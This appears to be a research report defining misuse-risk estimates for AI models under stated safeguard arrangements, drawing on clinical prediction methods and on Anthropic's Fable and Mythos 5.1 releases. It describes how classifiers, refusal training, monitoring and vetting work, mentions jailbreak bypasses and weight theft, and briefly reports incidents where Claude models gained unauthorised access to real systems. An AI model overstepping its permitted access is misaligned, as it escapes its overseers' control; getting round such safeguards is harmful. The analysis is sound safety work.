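# Misuse risk with and without safeguards: defining what an AI risk estimate predicts

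## What a misuse-risk estimate predicts

Misuse risk is the probability, or the expected amount, of a stated harm that people cause with an AI model's help within a stated period. Developers worry most about harms such as attacks on computer systems and the production of biological or chemical weapons. Companies that build large models assess misuse risk before a release to help them decide who may use the model and what safeguards it needs. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from using a model's abilities to cause harm. Because safeguards change how much harm people can do with a model, an estimate means little unless its author states which ones it assumes.

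In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released one large language model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's accompanying *System Card* (2026) describes them as "sharing identical model weights", the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has some of those safeguards lifted, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which announced the successors in November, again presents a single underlying model, with recently expanded verification programs for biology and cybersecurity. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the newer system card, calls Mythos's more permissive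 safeguards the only difference between the two.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, so a risk estimate for the weights alone must be the same for both, yet somebody planning a cyberattack would find them very different. When Fable's safeguards flag a request, most interfaces pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The safeguards consistently flagged requests in Anthropic's cyber tests, so the company concluded that Fable 5.1 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. With the safeguards off, the same weights produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on a test built around since-patched flaws in the Firefox browser. Neither result is itself a measure of risk, because both record what a system does when testers ask it for something. The comparison with Opus 4.8 also holds only for requests that the safeguards catch. It doesn't cover a user who finds a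 bypass (often called a jailbreak), which is a way of getting a safeguarded model to give help that it should withhold. Anthropic describes bypasses of Fable 5.1 as extremely difficult but possible.

The product names also don't show which safeguards are in force. The system card describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in one place and "no safeguards" in another. The first description is accurate, since Mythos 5.1 still refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. There are also more than two safeguard arrangements. Every business on Anthropic's enterprise plan can use Claude Security, a product that runs on Mythos 5.1 but only scans code for flaws and suggests repairs. When Anthropic launched the first Fable and Mythos pair in June 2026, it gave selected cyberdefenders access with the cyber safeguards removed and the biology and chemistry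 safeguards still on, and it planned a program for biologists with the opposite arrangement. An estimate therefore has to list the specific safeguards it assumes, rather than just "with safeguards" or "without safeguards".

### Where safeguards act

Refusal training changes a model's weights so that the model tends to decline certain requests. The tendency remains if the weights are copied or stolen, but anyone who has them can try to remove it with further training.

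Classifiers are AI systems, separate from the model, that screen its traffic and block what looks like misuse. For cyber requests to Fable 5.1, a small detector screens the model's internal activity in every conversation and escalates anything suspicious to a second language model, which helps decide whether to block. At the June launch, Anthropic's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival system. They fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Most users are harmless, so that figure doesn't measure how often the classifiers stop the few who mean harm.

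Monitoring and bans apply to the whole account. An attacker can spread a project over many innocent-looking requests, and a filter that judges one exchange at a time may miss the pattern. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days partly for this reason.

Vetted access acts earlier still, when someone asks to use the model or to be exempt from a classifier. Unlike the other safeguards, it changes who uses the model without changing the model's answers.

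Developers add measures to keep these four working. For chemical and biological risks, Anthropic lists rewards for outsiders who report bypasses, rapid response when one appears, and security against theft of the weights. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without its classifiers, account checks and vetting. With all these safeguards in place, the company judges the remaining catastrophic risk in this category low, "but still not negligible". This estimate applies only to that set of safeguards, so changing the set would require a new estimate.

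A helpful-only model is a version trained to answer all requests, which developers use to find out what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Anthropic ran much of its biological and chemical testing on an early helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 because refusals lowered the scores. This version is different from Mythos 5.1 itself, which vetted customers use and which still refuses some requests. Outside users never get the helpful-only model, so its test results describe abilities, and estimating real-world harm from them requires further assumptions about people.

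### Estimand, estimator and estimate

Statisticians use separate terms for the quantity being estimated, the method and the result. For example, a woman might want to know how long her bus ride to work will take on an average weekday next month. That average is the estimand, which she fixes before choosing a method or data. She decides to time ten rides and take the mean, which is her estimator. The result, 34 minutes, is her estimate. Then the city announces that it will close the bus lane. Her timing and arithmetic were correct, but 34 minutes describes rides with the lane open. Timing more of those rides would not help, because she now needs a different estimand, the average ride time with the lane closed.

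Safeguards can affect how much misuse occurs, so a year without a serious incident on Fable 5.1 would be evidence about the model with its classifiers running, but only weak evidence about the same weights without them.

Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, brought this vocabulary from international guidelines on clinical trials into the evaluation of AI models. They ask evaluators to specify what to measure, over which population, how to collect the data (including how to handle gaps), and how to summarize the results. One of their examples shows that an estimator can be accurate on average and still be a poor guide to a particular choice. They repeatedly fitted two models to Californian house prices and scored each with cross-validation, a standard technique that tests a model on data held back from fitting. The scores for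 both models were almost exactly right on average, but the worse model scored better in about 75% of individual runs.

In AI safety, "uplift" means how much better people do at a task, or how much more harm to expect, with a model than without it, but the estimand is not fixed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents how the term's meaning varies. A RAND paper counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute ties the term to bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the word, but has applied it to the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison. Readers who pool these results are averaging different quantities. The baseline also varies. Anthropic refers to help that an attacker could not have got from other sources, such as search engines, but its finding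 of no cyber uplift for Fable 5.1 is relative to Opus 4.8, which is itself a capable model.

### The parts of a full definition

A misuse-risk estimand needs six parts. The table fills them in for an imaginary estimate about Fable 5.1.

| Part | Question it answers | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Whose or what outcome counts? | The whole public deployment |
| Population of users | Who can use the model? | Anyone able to open an account, including people who intend harm |
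| Harm | Which events, and how bad? | Cyberattacks that used the model and each cost victims over $1 million |
| Time zero | From what moment does the prediction run? | The day of release |
| Horizon | For how long? | Twelve months |
| Safeguards assumed | Which measures are in force, and in what state? | The release-day classifiers, fallback model, monitoring and bans |

The unit of a risk estimate is easy to overlook because in medicine it is nearly always a patient. For an AI model, it could be a request, an account, a would-be attacker or the whole deployment, and the choice changes how alarming the estimate looks. If one conversation in a billion leads to a serious attack, the risk per conversation is negligible, but the expected number of attacks in a year with a billion conversations is one.

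The definition should include the population of users because misuse requires a user. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a capability as value neutral and risky only through what a person intends and does. The two Claude releases, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, differ in both their safeguards and their users, so a count of incidents cannot separate the two effects. If Mythos 5.1 caused no more harm in a year than Fable 5.1, that would not show that the lifted safeguards were useless, because Anthropic lifted them for people it had vetted.

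A misuse-risk estimate can express harm as a probability or an expected amount. The probability of at least one attack does not distinguish a year with one attack from a year with fifty. An expected amount does, but a tiny chance of an enormous disaster can dominate it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), an example argument that a developer might use to justify a release, uses an expected amount, with the claim that the safeguards keep expected large-scale harm below a threshold T. Company policies often use a different kind of threshold. For example, a model crosses Anthropic's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them. This threshold concerns ability and specifies neither a time horizon nor how many people would try, so crossing it does not imply a risk of any particular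 size.

The first Fable release suggests that a misuse-risk estimate can depend on when its period starts (time zero) and how long that period lasts (the horizon). After the June launch, Anthropic suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later restored it. A twelve-month estimate that starts at launch includes the suspension, when customers could not use either model, while one that starts when access was restored does not. The two estimates could therefore differ even if the safeguards and the users were otherwise the same.

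### Risk under a stated arrangement

The last row of the table calls for some notation. In the study of cause and effect, a potential outcome is what would happen to a unit under one specified treatment, whether or not the unit receives it. *Orthogonal Uplift Learning with Permutation-Invariant Representations for Combinatorial Treatments* (2026), a paper on estimating the effects of treatments, follows the usual convention and writes Y(t) for the outcome under treatment t. For misuse, let s stand for an arrangement of safeguards and Y(s) for the amount of harm over the horizon if that arrangement were in force. Then

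R(s) = E[Y(s)],

where E means the expected value. R(s) is the risk if safeguard arrangement s is in force, with the other five parts of the definition held fixed. Anyone who prefers a probability can let Y(s) be 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it does not, and the formula stays the same.

The difference R(s₀) − R(s₁) is the harm that moving from arrangement s₀ to s₁ would prevent. Nobody can observe both terms for the same deployment over the same year. The public has Fable 5.1 with its classifiers on, so the risk of offering the public the Mythos arrangement is a potential outcome that Anthropic has chosen not to bring about. That risk is still a definite quantity, and anyone deciding whether to lift the classifiers needs an estimate of it.

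Three kinds of arrangement deserve names:

- No-safeguard risk is the misuse risk if a named set of safeguards were absent for the whole period.
- Deployed-safeguard risk is the misuse risk under the safeguards as they actually operate, gaps and exemptions included.
- Later-safeguard risk is the misuse risk if safeguards start, change or are under repair at a stated time, or by a stated rule, after release.

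Estimates of misuse risk with and without safeguards can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose model A would lead to 20 serious incidents a year without safeguards but leads to 1 with its current ones, while model B, which its developer ships without safeguards, leads to 3. Model B is doing more damage now, but model A would be more dangerous if it were stolen or left unprotected. A ranking by "misuse risk" could therefore put either model first, depending on which estimate it uses.

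The three-way distinction comes from clinical prediction research, which separates a patient's risk with no treatment, under current treatment and with treatment started later. This report applies it to AI misuse by analogy. Binette and Reiter appear to be the closest precedent, but they discuss benchmarks and model ranking, and their examples don't include misuse. Safety practice already has part of the idea under different terms. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* distinguishes an assistant before mitigation from the same assistant with its safeguards. Medicine adds the requirement to state which of these risks a number refers to, and a category for treatment that begins partway through. Its estimation methods are harder to borrow because people who misuse AI may study the safeguards in order to defeat them, which patients don't usually do with a drug.

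## How clinical prediction separates risk from treatment

A clinical prediction model is a formula that turns what a doctor knows about a patient today into the probability of a later event, such as a heart attack within ten years. Researchers usually fit the formula to the records of earlier patients. Doctors use it to tell new patients what to expect and to help decide whom to treat. But some patients in the records started treatment along the way, and the treatment changed what happened to them. As van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues point out in *Prediction meets causal inference* (2020), "a patient's risk" could therefore mean the risk with no treatment, the risk under current standard treatment, or the risk of having the event before treatment begins. For many published models, it is unclear which of these risks the number represents.

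A doctor knows which treatments a patient is taking at time zero, but nobody knows then who will start treatment later. Later treatment therefore can't go into the model as another patient characteristic, and researchers have to decide how the prediction question should account for it.

### From drug trials to predictions

Van Geloven and colleagues propose a framework adapted from a guideline for drug trials, ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), often called the E9 addendum. ICH, the International Council for Harmonisation, works with drug regulators from several regions to set common technical requirements for medicines. Its addendum addresses "intercurrent events", which happen after treatment begins and affect what the trial's measurements mean or whether they exist at all. For example, two patients may start the same drug and end with the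 same result, but if one also took a second medicine, the two results carry different information about the drug.

ICH describes five strategies for such events. In a trial of an asthma drug, for example, patients may use a rescue inhaler when they need it. A treatment policy strategy uses every patient's outcome, whether or not they used the inhaler. A hypothetical strategy estimates what the outcome would have been under different conditions, such as if no inhaler had been available. A composite strategy counts inhaler use itself as a failure. A while-on-treatment strategy considers only the period before a patient first uses the inhaler. A principal stratum strategy covers only a particular kind of patient, such as those who would never need the inhaler if they took the drug.

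Trials compare treatments, whereas a prediction model gives the expected outcome for patients with certain characteristics. Four of the strategies also apply to prediction. Van Geloven and colleagues left out the principal stratum because it refers to a counterfactual group with no immediate analogue in prediction. People belong to a principal stratum because of what would happen to them under treatments they may never receive, so a doctor making a prediction at time zero cannot tell whether a patient belongs to it. ICH warns against confusing such a group with the patients who actually had the event in a trial.

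### Four risks for one patient

Let T be the time from the prediction to the event, V the time until treatment starts, h the horizon and X the patient's characteristics at time zero. For simplicity, the framework considers one treatment. At time zero, no patient has had the event or started treatment, and anyone who later starts treatment stays on it.

The ignore-treatment risk is

P(T ≤ h | X),

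the probability that the event happens by the horizon, whether or not treatment starts first. V does not appear, because later treatment is simply part of ordinary care. This is the number for a patient who wants to know what is likely to happen to her, given how doctors usually behave. It is also the closest medical relative of deployed-safeguard risk.

For the composite risk, starting treatment counts as an event too:

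P(min(T, V) ≤ h | X).

Here min(T, V) is the time of the event or the treatment, whichever comes first. Combining the two makes sense when doctors use the treatment only if the event is imminent. For example, someone who needs an urgent procedure to open a coronary artery would probably have had a heart attack without it. One minus the composite risk is also useful because it is the chance of staying well without needing treatment.

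The while-untreated risk is

P(T ≤ h, T < V | X),

the probability that the event happens by the horizon and before treatment. A typical use is the risk of dying on the waiting list for a liver transplant. Someone who dies after the operation did not die on the list, so that death doesn't count. A low while-untreated risk can therefore mean that the disease is mild, or that the hospital operates quickly.

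Only the hypothetical risk needs a potential outcome. Write T(v) for the time at which the event would happen if treatment started at time v. Setting v to infinity means that treatment never starts, and the risk is

P(T(∞) ≤ h | X).

The hypothetical risk is the risk if a person is never treated, such as a couple's chance of a natural pregnancy if they never use IVF. Both this and the while-untreated risk could be called "the risk without treatment", but they differ for anyone who would in fact receive treatment. If a patient gets a transplant in month three of a ten-year period, the while-untreated risk counts only what happens to her before the transplant. The hypothetical risk is calculated as if she stayed untreated, and at risk, for all ten years. No-safeguard risk is hypothetical in the same way.

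The while-untreated risk cannot exceed the ignore-treatment risk, which cannot exceed the composite risk, because the ignore-treatment count includes every event that happens before treatment, and the composite count includes every event in the ignore-treatment count. The hypothetical risk also lies between the while-untreated and composite risks, provided that removing treatment changes nothing for patients before they would have started it. Under that assumption, patients who have the event before treatment would still have it, and those who reach the horizon with neither event nor treatment would still be well, so only the outcomes of treated patients are unknown.

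### Other starting times, and the doctors' own rule

"Never" is one value of v. If time is in years, P(T(1) ≤ h | X) is the risk if treatment starts after one year for everyone who has not had the event by then. Van Geloven and colleagues mention this as another hypothetical risk but work out only the untreated one. Any start after the horizon h gives the same risk as "never".

A start time can also follow a rule. Let g be a rule that sets v from a patient's history, for example "start when the blood test passes a certain level". Now suppose g is exactly the rule that the doctors in the records followed. Each patient would then start treatment when she really did, her event would come when it really came, and

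P(T(g) ≤ h | X) = P(T ≤ h | X).

When the chosen treatment strategy is current care, the hypothetical risk is the same as the ignore-treatment risk. Current care is therefore one treatment strategy among many. Researchers can observe its results directly in the records, but they have to infer what would have happened under any other rule. Later-safeguard risk is also a hypothetical risk, since it assumes that safeguards are added at a stated time or according to a stated rule.

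Because so many scenarios are possible, the chosen one needs exact wording. ICH gives the example of "if the patient does not take additional medication", which could mean that the medicine is unavailable or that the patient turns out not to need it. In the seminar *Prediction under interventions*, van Geloven (2024) raised a similar problem with the five-year risk of a patient who "decides not to use" blood-pressure drugs. Her risk depends on whether she starts taking them later, so it is a definite quantity only if the scenario specifies that she takes none during the five years.

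### The Dutch dialysis patients

To see how much the four risks can differ, van Geloven and colleagues used records of 2,045 Dutch patients with kidney failure who began dialysis between 1997 and 2007. Death was the event and a kidney transplant was the treatment. During follow-up, which ran to early 2015, 749 patients received a transplant and 1,470 died, 248 of them after a transplant. Estimating the ignore-treatment risk required data on deaths after transplant, but the original study stopped following patients once they had a transplant, so the researchers traced later deaths through a national registry.

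The table gives their ten-year results for a patient aged 50 who starts haemodialysis, in which a machine filters the blood.

| Risk | Ten-year result | What happens to transplants in the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 59–62% die | Nobody receives one |
| Ignore treatment | 43% die | Deaths count both before and after one |
| While untreated | 34% die before a transplant | Deaths after one do not count |
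| Composite | 95% die or receive a transplant | Receiving one counts as an event |

The composite figure means that the patient has a 5% chance of being alive after ten years without a transplant.

Of 100 such patients, about 34 die waiting and 5 are still alive on dialysis after ten years, which leaves 61 who receive a transplant. In all, 43 die within the ten years, so about 9 of those 61 die after the operation. The estimates imply that 25 to 28 of the same 61 would die if nobody received a transplant. Transplants therefore prevent roughly 16 to 19 deaths per 100 patients. These subtractions are approximate because the estimates come from separate models, whose results need not add up exactly.

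Fewer patients receive a transplant at 70, so the hypothetical and ignore-treatment risks are closer together. The composite risk is nearly the same at both ages, because younger patients are less likely to die but more likely to get a new kidney. Anyone who read it as a measure of how ill patients are would wrongly conclude that age hardly matters.

The range of 59–62% comes from four estimates of the hypothetical risk. The researchers either stopped each patient's follow-up at the transplant, or kept the later follow-up, modelled the effect of the transplant and set it to zero. They ran each approach with and without an adjustment for changes in other illnesses, body mass index and blood calcium. The close agreement suggests that the result depends little on the choice between these methods, but the range is not a margin of error, and the paper gives none. All four estimates would be wrong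 if surgeons chose patients by something missing from the data, such as frailty. Without any assumption about how surgeons chose, the data only narrow the untreated risk to between 34% and 95%.

### A current-care risk in use as an untreated risk

QRISK3 is a well-known example of a risk estimate that is misread. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017), in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, used the records of 7.89 million patients in England to predict the ten-year risk of coronary heart disease and certain strokes. They excluded anyone already taking statins, which lower cholesterol, but patients who started statins later stayed in the data. Follow-up ended only when a patient was diagnosed, died or left the practice, or when the records ended. QRISK3 therefore estimates an ignore-treatment risk, which includes the effect of any statins patients started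 during follow-up.

Doctors in the UK use QRISK to help decide who should start taking statins. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues explain in *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (2025) that this decision requires the patient's risk without statins. The national guidance that Hippisley-Cox and colleagues followed classes a ten-year risk of 10% or more as high. A patient with a predicted risk of 9% may seem not to need a statin, even though the risk among similar patients in the records was that low partly because some of them later took one.

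Xu, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of Cardiovascular Disease Risk Accounting for Future Initiation of Statin Treatment*, examined how much this matters in practice. They built comparable models from the records of 1.68 million patients in England, of whom 237,806 started statins during follow-up. To estimate the risk without statins, they used the finding from clinical trials that statins cut risk by 25%. The correction raised the average estimated ten-year risk from 17.3% to 18.5% for men aged 65, and from 9.91% to 10.4% for women of the same age, just over the 10% threshold. Even so, few individuals moved into the high-risk group, and the correction had little effect on treatment decisions.

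The mistake caused a small error in this population because only about one patient in seven started statins, and the drugs remove just a quarter of the risk. Among the 50-year-olds on dialysis, most received the treatment and it prevented many deaths, so the same mistake would have produced an error of 16 to 19 percentage points. The size of the error depends on how many people get the treatment and how well it works, and users of a prediction model can't tell either from the predicted risk.

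### The Covid-19 models

*The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* (Prosepe, Groenwold and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 33 papers on Covid-19 prediction models that had appeared by early May 2020, and compared each model's recommended use with how the analysis had handled treatment. In 21 papers (64%), the researchers recommended the model for decisions about starting treatment, a use their analysis did not support. Another 7 (21%) left it unclear which risk they were estimating. The aim and the analysis clearly matched in only 5 (15%), all of which set out to predict a composite outcome and did so.

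Of the 21 mismatched papers, 12 never mentioned treatment after time zero, five mentioned it without accounting for it, and four made it part of the outcome. Including treatment in the outcome is a particularly poor way to predict who needs intensive care, because it gives high scores to patients whom doctors already tended to send there. No paper in the review estimated the hypothetical risk, which decisions about starting treatment usually require.

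Haste was not the only cause. Van Geloven and colleagues cite an earlier review of 16 models that predicted death among dialysis patients. For five models, the researchers ended follow-up at transplant, which implies a hypothetical risk, but none explained how this affected what the result meant. Of the other research teams, three counted deaths after a transplant, three excluded patients who later received one, and five did not say how they had handled transplants.

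Prosepe and colleagues also estimated all four risks from national data on 22,251 hospital patients in the Netherlands, with admission to intensive care as the treatment. For a 75-year-old man with two other medical conditions, the 28-day estimates were 46% for the composite risk, 40% for ignore treatment, 39% for the hypothetical risk and 33% for while untreated. The hypothetical estimate is clearly wrong, because if intensive care saves lives, the risk of death without it should be higher than the 40% risk under current care. The researchers attribute the error to missing data on breathing rate and oxygen level, which affect both who goes to intensive care and who dies.

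The other three figures show roughly how far off the estimate could be. The untreated risk cannot exceed the composite risk, so if intensive care does no harm on average, the untreated risk should lie between about 40% and 46%. The researchers chose the right estimand for a treatment decision but got a wrong answer because they could not estimate it reliably from the data.

### What each risk needs

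The ignore-treatment, composite and while-untreated risks describe recorded events, so researchers can estimate them with standard methods for survival data. Researchers must assume that patients who dropped out of the study were not unusually likely or unlikely to have the event. Estimating the ignore-treatment risk also requires follow-up after treatment starts.

The harder condition for applying all three risks to new patients is that doctors keep treating similar patients at similar rates and times. If hospitals gave transplants to more 50-year-olds than Dutch hospitals did in the study, 34% would be too high for the chance of dying before a transplant, and 95% would be too low for the chance of dying or receiving one. The 43% would also be too high, as long as the additional transplants saved lives too. Nobody can check in advance that treatment policy will stay the same, and a model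 that doctors use to decide on treatment may itself change the policy, a problem known as the prediction paradox.

A hypothetical untreated risk is the risk if nobody receives the treatment, so it doesn't depend on future treatment policy. But estimating it requires three causal assumptions about the records.

Exchangeability means that treated and untreated patients are comparable once researchers account for the differences they have measured. It holds only if the data include enough of what influenced both the doctors' choices and the patients' outcomes. This usually requires repeated measurements, because doctors adjust treatment as a patient's condition changes. Researchers can then give untreated patients more weight to represent similar patients who started treatment. If only a quarter of patients with a certain history are still untreated after two years, each of them counts four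 times, representing themselves and three patients who started treatment.

Consistency means that the outcome observed under a treatment equals the potential outcome defined for that treatment. For the untreated risk, this requires that a patient who goes without treatment today fares the same as she would if the treatment did not exist. Consistency would fail if people took better care of themselves because they knew no treatment was available.

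Positivity means that each relevant kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment being compared. If doctors treat everyone with a certain condition within a year, the records contain no data on how these patients fare untreated beyond that year. Researchers may then have to predict outcomes over a shorter period.

Data alone cannot confirm all of this, so some statisticians would rather avoid hypothetical risks and, in a phrase van Geloven and colleagues quote, "stick to this world". Van Geloven and colleagues answer that the intended use should determine the estimand, and that researchers can test how much the result changes when the assumptions do. ICH also puts the question first, but it advises trial planners to consider a different estimand if they cannot reliably estimate the one they want. That is sensible when the easier estimand still helps with the decision. But a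 doctor deciding whether to start a treatment may need an estimate of the risk without that treatment, even if it is less certain than an estimate of the risk under current care.

### Work since 2020

Researchers now usually call this field prediction under interventions. Ordinary prediction estimates how often an event happens to people with certain characteristics, and most research on treatment effects estimates how much difference a treatment makes. Prediction under interventions estimates the risk itself under each option. A patient may want to know each of these risks, because a treatment that halves risk lowers a 40% risk by 20 percentage points but a 1% risk by only half a point.

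For *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (2021), Lin, Sperrin and colleagues searched the health literature up to the end of 2019 and found only 13 papers that met their criteria. In some, researchers added treatment effects from trials to a prediction model, as Xu and colleagues later did for statins. In most, they estimated both risks and treatment effects from the same observational records. The first approach relies on the trial results applying to the new population, and the second relies on the records containing the reasons for treatment. Lin and colleagues described the techniques for checking such models as "still in their infancy".

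Checking these predictions is difficult because nobody observes the untreated outcome of a treated patient. One method compares the predictions with outcomes among patients who happened to stay untreated, though these patients are a selected group. *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in* (2018) made this comparison for statins. Among patients who did not start statins during follow-up, a model that ignored later statin use predicted too little risk, while one that adjusted for it was almost exactly right on average. Keogh and Van Geloven (2024), in *Prediction Under Interventions*, used simulations with known answers to show that the comparison can make a correct model look badly calibrated. They proposed ending each patient's record when the patient departs from the treatment strategy in question and weighting those who remain. This worked when the causal assumptions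 held. When they deliberately broke those assumptions, the results were biased, though usually less than with the simple comparison.

Keogh and Van Geloven also defined the estimand more generally, as the risk under any stated treatment strategy rather than only under no treatment. They applied it to 43,190 people on the American waiting list for liver transplants, predicting death or removal from the list because of worsening health. The average three-year risk was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. The model ranked patients reasonably well by their risk without a transplant, but only slightly better than chance by their risk with one. Someone allocating livers could therefore learn more from it about who is in danger than about who will do well after the operation.

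Repeated predictions cause another problem. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with models built from the records of four million people in the UK. Its invented patient, Jane, is 65 and has diabetes and high blood pressure. An ordinary prediction model estimates her ten-year cardiovascular risk at 17.68% if she takes blood-pressure drugs and 15.32% if she does not. The drugs look harmful because doctors tend to prescribe them to people who are already at higher risk. With the treatment effect fixed at the value from trials, the estimates become 12.79% with the drugs and 17.25% without.

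Jane starts the drugs, and three months later her blood pressure has fallen. The same corrected model now gives 11.05% with the drugs and 14.96% without. But her risk without the drugs should not have dropped, since nothing changed except that the drugs worked. The model counts their benefit twice, once through the treatment and once through the lower blood pressure. Sperrin and colleagues avoid this by still entering her pre-treatment blood pressure, which gives 13.01% and 17.54% at both visits. This assumes that her untreated blood pressure would have stayed the same, which becomes less plausible over the years.

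The main checks by Sperrin and colleagues also assume that the treatment effects from trials are correct. When they tried Keogh and Van Geloven's weighting method, which does not need that assumption, a few patients received very large weights, so the effective sample size was a small fraction of the actual one. Some estimated treatment effects were in the wrong direction. The team concluded that their data, despite the four million records, supported neither positivity nor exchangeability for this check.

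## When a safeguard counts as a treatment

Medicine's four risks differ in how they handle treatment, so they help with AI misuse only if safeguards resemble treatments closely enough. The argument that they do has three premises:

1. People can give or withhold a treatment while the patient stays the same.
2. They give it in order to change the outcome.
3. Somebody has to decide whether to give it.

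If safeguards meet these conditions, anyone estimating misuse risk has to state which safeguards are in force, just as a clinician estimating a patient's risk has to state the treatment.

The first condition separates treatments from characteristics. The same man could take a statin or not, so his doctor can compare his risk with and without it. His age also affects his risk, but it is not a treatment because his doctor can't change it. The second condition concerns purpose, whether or not the measure works. A drug that turns out to be ineffective is still a treatment, and a classifier that attackers easily get round is still a safeguard. A price rise that happens to deter a few attackers is not a safeguard, although an estimate may have to account for it. The third condition explains why anyone needs a hypothetical risk. If there were no decision to make, a forecast under current care would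 be enough.

Classifiers meet all three conditions. At the June 2026 launch, Anthropic tested how well-behaved Mythos 5 was and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar, "given that they are the same underlying model". That inference relies on the model staying the same when the safeguards around it change. The classifiers also have a clear purpose, since Anthropic trained its cyber classifiers on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks from its own automated testers. For the decision, Anthropic sorts models into two tiers of cyber risk to help it choose what protections to build before a broad release. Mythos 5.1 fell into the lower tier, but it did so well in tests with the safeguards off that Anthropic added extra blocks to the public version anyway, much as a doctor prescribes statins based on what would happen without them.

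### Whether refusal training leaves the same model

Refusal training fits the first condition less easily. It changes the model's weights, so a critic can argue that the "untreated" model is a different model, and that comparing the two is like comparing two different patients, rather than one patient with and without treatment.

A permanent change is not enough to support this objection. A kidney transplant permanently changes a patient's body, but the patient is still the same person. However, the patient existed before the operation, while the released model never existed without its refusals. Anthropic first trains a general network on a large body of text, then trains it further to be an assistant with certain values. "The model without refusal training" could therefore mean the network before the second stage, a helpful-only version, or the released model after somebody has trained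 the refusals away.

These versions may differ in ability as well as willingness to help. Biology experts who worked mostly with a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 found that its plans were overoptimistic and that it overstated what its designs could do. Anthropic saw some of the same faults in the released model but thinks they may be worse in the helpful-only one. If so, a test of the helpful-only version could understate how much the released model would help someone who got past its refusals.

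An estimate therefore has to specify which untreated version it uses. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* defines its assistant before mitigation as helpful-only, so refusal training is one of the safeguards removed in the comparison. Removing it changes the model's weights, but the comparison still makes sense if the unit is the whole deployment, because a developer could offer either set of weights to the same public over the same year.

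### Whether anyone can use the bare model

Another objection is that the public can use a model like Fable 5.1 only through its classifiers. On this view, the deployed system is the only meaningful thing to assess, because nobody can use the weights alone.

Some people do run these models without safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and a fourth in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. In all four, testers had deliberately run the models without cyber safeguards. The incidents are not evidence about how much misuse would occur, because nobody had asked the models to do harm. Models could also be run without safeguards if someone stole the weights. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026),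 published in February, considers a thief who keeps a private copy and one who makes a version without safeguards widely available. The company thinks that most attackers would find the weights very hard to steal, and that the second outcome is unlikely.

A developer deciding whether to keep its classifiers would need to know the risk without them, even if nobody ever ran the model without safeguards. Similarly, a doctor would still want to know a patient's risk off statins before advising her to stop, even if every patient at the clinic took them. The objection does hold for someone forecasting next year's incidents with the current safeguards in place, who needs to consider only the deployed system.

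### Treatment and background care

Both objections are about which untreated state is the real one. Clinical researchers avoid this problem by defining "untreated" relative to the decision they are studying. The Dutch kidney patients counted as untreated until they had a transplant, even though all of them were on dialysis and most would have died quickly without it. The researchers were studying transplants, so they counted dialysis as background care. In a study of when to start dialysis, dialysis would be the treatment.

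If a patient is already taking a drug at time zero, researchers can handle the treatment in a third way, by entering it in the model as one of her characteristics.

The same divisions apply to safeguards. A safeguard is the treatment if the decision is whether to use it. It is background if it operates outside the model and stays in place whichever option the decision-maker chooses. It is part of the model if it is already in the weights at time zero and none of the options would change it.

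This flexibility would let a developer count its classifiers and bans as background, remove one minor filter, and report a reassuringly low "risk without safeguards". That number might be accurate, but most readers would misunderstand it. No-safeguard risk therefore always refers to a named set of safeguards.

Background safeguards can also depend on the treatment. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* describes classifiers that block harmful requests and log them. Repeated suspicious requests lead to a suspension and then a ban, and the bypasses that the classifiers detect are added to training data for updates every 24 hours. Without the classifiers, the bans and updates would lose much of the information they depend on. Someone estimating the risk "without classifiers but with everything else the same" could assume that bans continue at the old rate, or only at the rate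 that the remaining detection would allow. The second assumption is the useful one for deciding whether to remove the classifiers, because it describes what would happen if they were removed.

### Seven hard cases

The table applies this test to seven safeguards.

| Safeguard | Treatment when someone is… | Background when someone is… | Part of the model when someone is… |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | planning a training run | – | making any decision after training |
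| Refusal training | choosing which weights to release | – | deciding about classifiers, bans or access |
| External classifier | deciding whether to add or lift it | deciding about bans | – |
| Account bans | setting the rules for bans | deciding about a classifier | – |
| Vetted access | widening or closing the program | deciding about the public version | – |
| DNA-synthesis screening | deciding whether the law should require it | deciding whether to release a model | – |
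| Removable safeguards in open weights | choosing what to build in before release | – | using or hosting an unaltered copy |

Developers can filter documents on dangerous subjects out of a model's training data. Any such filtering affected Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 equally, so comparing the two models can't show its effect. To measure that effect, a developer would have to train one model on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, with time zero set before training begins. A test of a finished model "with safeguards off" therefore still includes any effects of the filtering.

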